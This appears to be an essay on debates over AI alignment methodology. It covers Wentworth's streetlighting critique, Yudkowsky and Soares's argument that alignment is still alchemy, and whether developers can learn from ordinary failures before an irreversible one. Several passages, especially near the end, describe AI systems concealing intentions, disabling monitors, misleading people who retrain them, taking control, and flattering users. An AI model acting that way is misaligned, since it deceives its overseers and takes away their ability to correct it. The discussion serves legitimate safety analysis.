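LeCun accused theorists of looking for their lost keys where the light was good rather than where they had dropped them. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth used the same image to criticize experimenters, arguing that most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy rather than because human survival depends on solving them.

Wentworth explains this partly by selection. One newcomer studies how to make a model reveal what it knows, correctly realizes after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for another field. Another studies debate between AI systems, produces modest results and keeps getting funding. The field can fill up with easier problems this way without either of them being dishonest. Wentworth acknowledges that this selection would occur even if the easy problems were the right ones, so his account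 does not establish that they are the wrong ones. He also thinks that researchers flinch away from the hardest problems, and suggests recruiting people with roughly the technical skills of a physics postdoc.

A later reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability", and that he got some facts wrong, such as the technical background of researchers in one training program. Other critics argued that mathematics about idealized agents can also be streetlighting, because it does not have to work on a real network.

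The streetlight image can support opposite conclusions because it assumes that everyone knows where the keys are. LeCun was looking for methods that work, and he could test a method by running it. Someone trying to make a superhuman system safe has no such test. Similarity scores are easy to compute, and theorems about simple cases are easier to prove than theorems about real networks, so both camps are searching where it is easier to look. It would be more useful to ask each camp what result would convince it to search elsewhere.

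### Alchemy as a warning

Yudkowsky and Soares revived Rahimi's comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its eleventh chapter, on how AI companies approach the alignment of superintelligence, is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science" (companion page, *Resources for Chapter 11*). Rahimi thought that better experiments could turn alchemy into something sounder, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that the field is still too immature to align superintelligence, and that if the attempt ended in catastrophe, nobody would be left to learn from it.

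*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page on the book's website, says that if alchemists in 1100 had offered half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, none would have worked. If six plans each had an independent 20 percent chance of success, there would be a 74 percent chance that at least one would succeed. But if all six depend on knowledge that nobody has, they all fail. Several monitors carried over from the same older model could similarly share a blind spot, so counting them as independent safeguards could overstate the protection they provide.

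Their main example of measurement without theory is the *Titan*, a submersible in which the company OceanGate took customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. OceanGate fitted the carbon-fiber hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and assured critics that these would warn of trouble. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, objected that the hull could fail within milliseconds, and the company fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in strain. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. The hull imploded on a dive in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

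A developer that relied on a similarity score would be in a comparable position. If the overlap between an old and a new model fell from 0.16 to 0.12, nobody could tell whether the drop was harmless. But the *Titan* case supports a narrower conclusion than that theory must come first. Lochridge understood the danger well enough to refuse to authorize crewed tests until someone had scanned the hull for flaws, and a scan is also a measurement. OceanGate needed a rule, set in advance, that any permanent change in strain would ground the vessel. AI developers could adopt similar rules without a theory, though they would have to tolerate false alarms, and the rules would not protect against dangers that their instruments do not detect.

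Critics reply that theory-first work on alignment has produced little of practical use. Some consider the older research on idealized agents a distraction, since it often assumed unlimited computing power or a clean boundary between an agent and the world. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on "vague theoretical arguments" and parables instead of evidence. Mechanize is an AI company defending its own work, but the complaint about usefulness has some merit. Researchers found today's monitors and steering methods mostly by experiment, and the theory of natural abstractions has not yet produced a comparable tool.

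Yudkowsky denies that he ever proposed getting everything right from pure theory. In *Irretrievability*, he points out that NASA lost its $813 million *Mars Observer* probe three days before it was due to enter orbit, even though its engineers knew all the relevant physics and had experience with earlier probes. The likely cause was a leak of fuel vapor that built up over 11 months in zero gravity, conditions that no test on Earth could fully reproduce. He concludes that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods. The shortage of usable theory therefore doesn't undermine his conclusion, though it is a reason to doubt that a theory will arrive in time.

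Neither side's case depends on being right about alchemists. Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a critical review of the book, notes that real alchemical texts were full of specific procedures. Yudkowsky agrees that alchemists had observations and working recipes, and suggests 19th-century metallurgy as a politer comparison for AI researchers who make no grand claims about superintelligence. Collier thinks the real disagreement is over whether progress will be continuous enough for people to learn from weaker systems before they face dangerous ones.

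### Learning from ordinary failures

Many everyday faults of AI systems meet the conditions under which earlier technologies became safer. They are small, frequent and visible. Developers can also correct every copy of a hosted model at once, which boilermakers could not do with boilers. Collier gives the example of Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. She writes that by September 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and such open hostility was extremely rare. Developers did not need a theory of what caused the hostility to make that improvement.

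Other ordinary harms are harder to learn from. A chatbot that flatters its users may draw some of them into dependency or even psychosis, and this can happen slowly and in private. Flattery also increases engagement, so the company may profit from it, as mill owners profited from running dangerous boilers. Someone has to look for such harms and have a reason to stop them.

For reversible harms, it is reasonable to use measured convergence as one piece of evidence among several. In the hospital, it could help the developer choose a monitor without having to prove that all minds share a concept of injury. The developer could test the monitor on past cases, then on live orders that a pharmacist also checks. The hospital would need a way to detect missed injuries and to return to the old system. An overdose can cause a patient irreversible harm, so the pharmacist should keep checking orders until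 the trials provide enough evidence about rare errors.

### When the first failure could be the last

The situation is much worse for harms that people could not undo, such as a superhuman system taking control from them. Such a failure would be large and rare. People might not notice it until too late if the system concealed its intentions, and they might no longer be able to correct it.

Even a well-designed means of correction can fail along with the system it is supposed to correct. In November 1982, as Yudkowsky recounts, engineers sent the *Viking 1* lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could not receive a fix. An AI system that can disable its monitors or mislead the people who retrain it poses the same problem, and it may also block correction deliberately.

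Collier argues that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have more than one attempt. She cites the predictability of scaling laws as support, but METR found in a 2026 analysis of OpenAI's published figures that pretraining loss had begun to fall much faster than those laws would predict. Faster progress can still be continuous, but it leaves less time to apply what people learn from each model. Yudkowsky makes a related objection, using the fall of France in 1940 as his example. German forces crossed the Ardennes one battalion after another, but France still had no time to rebuild its defenses around what it had learned.

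The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. According to a commenter on *Irretrievability*, the opposing side accepts that there will be a first critical attempt but expects to learn from experiments before it. Weak systems might try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would let researchers study the problem safely. Yudkowsky accepts that such experiments teach something but doubts that they teach enough, just as lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether to trust them with a billion.

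Measured convergence might show that lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, but the available measurements come from systems that could not take control if they tried. A concept of human consent could look the same in every model tested so far and still stop guiding behavior in the first model that has a real chance to ignore it. Developers can use convergence to decide what to study in weaker models, but it does not justify giving a stronger model the power to cause irreversible harm.
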